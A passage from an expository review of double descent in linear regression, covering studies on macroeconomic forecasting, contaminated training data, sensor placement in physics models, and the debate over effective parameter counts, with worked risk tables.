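The rise is also large compared with the variation between training samples. The excess risk, averaged over the noise, has a standard deviation of about 0.013 at n = 900 and 0.011 at n = 950, while the expected risk differs by 0.053 between the two sample sizes. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) makes this comparison formal with central limit theorems for the risk and confidence intervals at different sample sizes. The height of the simulated peak is much less informative, because it is an average of only 50 draws from a distribution with an infinite mean.

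### Macroeconomic forecasts

In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) looked for the double descent curve in monthly US data from 1959 to 2025. They forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment, using 399 months for training and 399 for testing. The features were the target's previous value and up to 122 principal components of the other series.

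The dataset has far too few variables to reach the threshold of 399 parameters, so the experiment adds synthetic copies of it. Each copy keeps the estimated common factors and replaces the rest of every series with random noise. For all four targets, the test error of the minimum-norm fit rises sharply near the threshold, then falls and levels off. Each copy adds 122 parameters, so the models on either side of the threshold have 367 and 489, and the curve skips the region where the expected risk would be infinite.

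Carriero and colleagues claim that the error in these curves descends a second time, but they don't claim that it falls below its lowest value before the peak. They test forecasting gains separately, with a different estimator. As the number of copies grows, the minimum-norm forecasts converge to those of a kernel ridge regression whose penalty is the total variance of the series' individual noise.

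This ridge estimator beat a standard factor model for 92% of the monthly series one month ahead, and for 99% at six and twelve months. One month ahead, the average reduction in root mean squared error was only 1%, and about a third of the improvements over the factor model were statistically significant. The gains are consistent but small, and they support a well-chosen penalty more than exact fitting. Carriero and colleagues similarly conclude that overparameterisation is not "intrinsically desirable".

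### Contaminated training data

In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) asks whether the second descent still occurs when the training set contains gross errors. The main simulations use 50 training samples, 20 relevant features and between 5 and 5,000 features in total, with 500 repetitions. In the contaminated runs, Werner adds 100 to some responses or some feature values, and always tests on clean data.

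With clean data and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the error is lowest at p = 20, peaks at p = 50 and never returns to its minimum. With a ratio below 1, the error past the peak falls below every value before it. Contaminating the features changes the results little. With contaminated responses, the error rises until p = 50 and then falls steadily, so there is only one descent, and by p = 5,000 it is close to the clean result. Werner calls this robustness surprising and reports that the minimum-norm fit outperforms robust alternatives such as regression with the Huber loss, which penalises large residuals less heavily.

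The formulas suggest a less favourable explanation. The table gives the expected excess risk for independent features with r² = 20 and σ² = 4. Contamination adds 100 to a tenth of the responses.

| Parameters p | Clean responses | Contaminated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2 | 131 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 692 |
| 40 | 17.8 | 4,460 |
| 60 | 25.6 | 5,580 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1,030 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

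The contaminated fit at p = 5,000 has a far lower excess risk than any of the smaller ones, but always predicting zero would have an excess risk of 20. Contamination raises the mean squared noise from 4 to about 1,000, so the effective signal-to-noise ratio is far below 1, and at such a low ratio the minimum-norm fit never beats this null risk. A fit with 100 features per sample is robust here because it barely responds to the data.

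When the features have mean 5 instead of 0, the error under contaminated responses stays near its small-p level after the peak. A nonzero mean gives the features one direction of very high variance, which works like an intercept. The fit probably uses this direction to reproduce the average contamination, and so makes the same shift in its predictions on the clean test data.

### Sensors and modes in physics

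Reduced-order models describe a physical system with a few patterns, called modes. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstruct weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid points, from sensor readings. They learn 100 modes from 1,381 past maps and estimate the mode coefficients by least squares. The samples are the readings from n sensors, with n at most 200, and the parameters are the coefficients of the p = 100 modes.

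The error peaks at n = 100. It is scaled so that predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1, and at the peak it is about 10 for carefully placed sensors and more than 100 for randomly placed ones. With random placement, the error also jumps to about 10 at n = 24, because one sensor sits where the modes hardly vary. Theories that average over random features cannot predict this jump, since it depends on the location of a single sensor.

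Klishin and colleagues trace each jump to a tiny eigenvalue of the matrix that least squares inverts. The variance formula also gives roughly the right heights for the jumps. Their noise is half the standard deviation of the data, so an eigenvalue u contributes an error of 0.5/√(44,219u). For the careful placement, the smallest eigenvalue they report is about 10⁻⁷, which gives an error of about 8. For the random placement, the smallest are about 10⁻⁸ at n = 24 and 10⁻¹⁰ at n = 100, which give errors of about 24 and 240.

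If the maps contain only the 100 modes and the sensors are noiseless, the error is zero from n = 100 onwards, lower than at any smaller n. With noise, Klishin and colleagues advise moving away from the peak in either direction, without saying which side is better. They call using equal numbers of sensors and modes, which is common in the field, the worst possible choice. A ridge penalty matched to the noise removed the peak. In a second experiment, they used the reconstruction inside a solver for the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, and some runs near the threshold diverged.

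### Data without a peak

The variance is large only if the fit divides by small positive eigenvalues, so a method that never does this has no peak at p = n. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) gives the linear echo state network as an example. This is a recurrent network with fixed random weights, where only a linear output layer is trained. Random projections of the inputs produced a clear peak near p = n, but the network's states did not.

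Each state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights shrink exponentially with age. The network's states effectively vary along only a few directions, however many units it has. If Gaussian features span only k directions, with k at most n − 2, the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as OLS on k features, and its expected variance is σ²k/(n − k − 1). For n = 100 and k = 20, this is 0.25σ² whether p is 50, 100 or 1,000. A peak would appear only if n fell to about k.

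However, the low rank is only numerical. In exact arithmetic, the weights never reach zero, and their tiny eigenvalues could still amplify noise. Moakher and colleagues point out that the weights quickly become zero in actual computations, and a very small ridge penalty would have a similar effect.

Principal component regression drops the small eigenvalues by fitting the response only on the k directions in which the training features vary most. For isotropic features at p = n, the limiting variance is 0.35σ² with the top half of the components, 3.6σ² with the top 90%, 40σ² with the top 99% and infinite with all of them. The method introduces bias because it ignores any signal in the directions it drops.

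Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, measured test error on 10,000 MNIST digits with random Fourier features. The error was U-shaped in k when the number of features was fixed, but adding features at a fixed k only lowered it.

### What the horizontal axis counts

Curth and colleagues use these results to argue that double descent, at least outside deep learning, does not contradict the textbook U-shaped curve. They respond to the 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues that named the phenomenon. Its tree experiment first adds parameters by adding leaves to a single tree, then, once that tree cannot grow further, by averaging more trees. The boosting experiment similarly switches from adding boosting rounds to averaging more models. The second descent starts exactly at the switch, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching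 earlier.

In their view, the effect of adding features also changes at p = n in linear regression. Up to that point, each new feature adds a fitted coefficient. Beyond it, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to least squares on n components derived from the features, so extra features only improve these components and don't add to their number. By varying the number of components and the number of extra features in turn, they produced curves with several peaks, some of them far from p = n.

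They then replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Least squares predicts at a new point with a weighted sum of the training responses, and the effective number is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test points. The error curves in all three experiments become U-shaped when plotted against this number.

For least squares, though, noise adds σ² times the sum of squared weights to the error of a prediction, so the effective number is n/σ² times the variance term. The values below are for isotropic Gaussian features with n = 100, r² = 4 and σ² = 1.

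| Parameters p | Effective number | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 11.47 |
| 200 | 101 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 3.71 |

The effective number is one component of the risk, so plotting the risk against it moves the peak to the far right, as expected. The effective number also does not determine the risk, since models with 50 and 200 parameters have almost the same effective number, but the larger one has three times the risk because of its bias. Practitioners choose p and cannot set the effective number directly, and the error as a function of p still peaks at p = n.

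The objection is sound for trees and boosting, where the experimenters decided when to switch. It does not apply to the least squares formulas, where p counts coefficients throughout and the estimator is X⁺y on both sides of the threshold. Curth and colleagues could move the peak in linear regression only by dropping principal components, which changes the estimator. They describe their account as complementary to the exact theory. It also corrects a common reading of the curve by showing that adding parameters past the threshold does not make a model more complex, in the sense of more sensitive to noise.

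*Double Descent* (2024) makes a related criticism that does apply to least squares. It argues that double descent in linear models is really about underfitting, and that observing it requires "some dross among the sequence of models". The noiseless weak-features example of Belkin, Hsu and Xu supports this, since the largest model had the lowest risk when the features were added in random order but not when they were added in order of importance.
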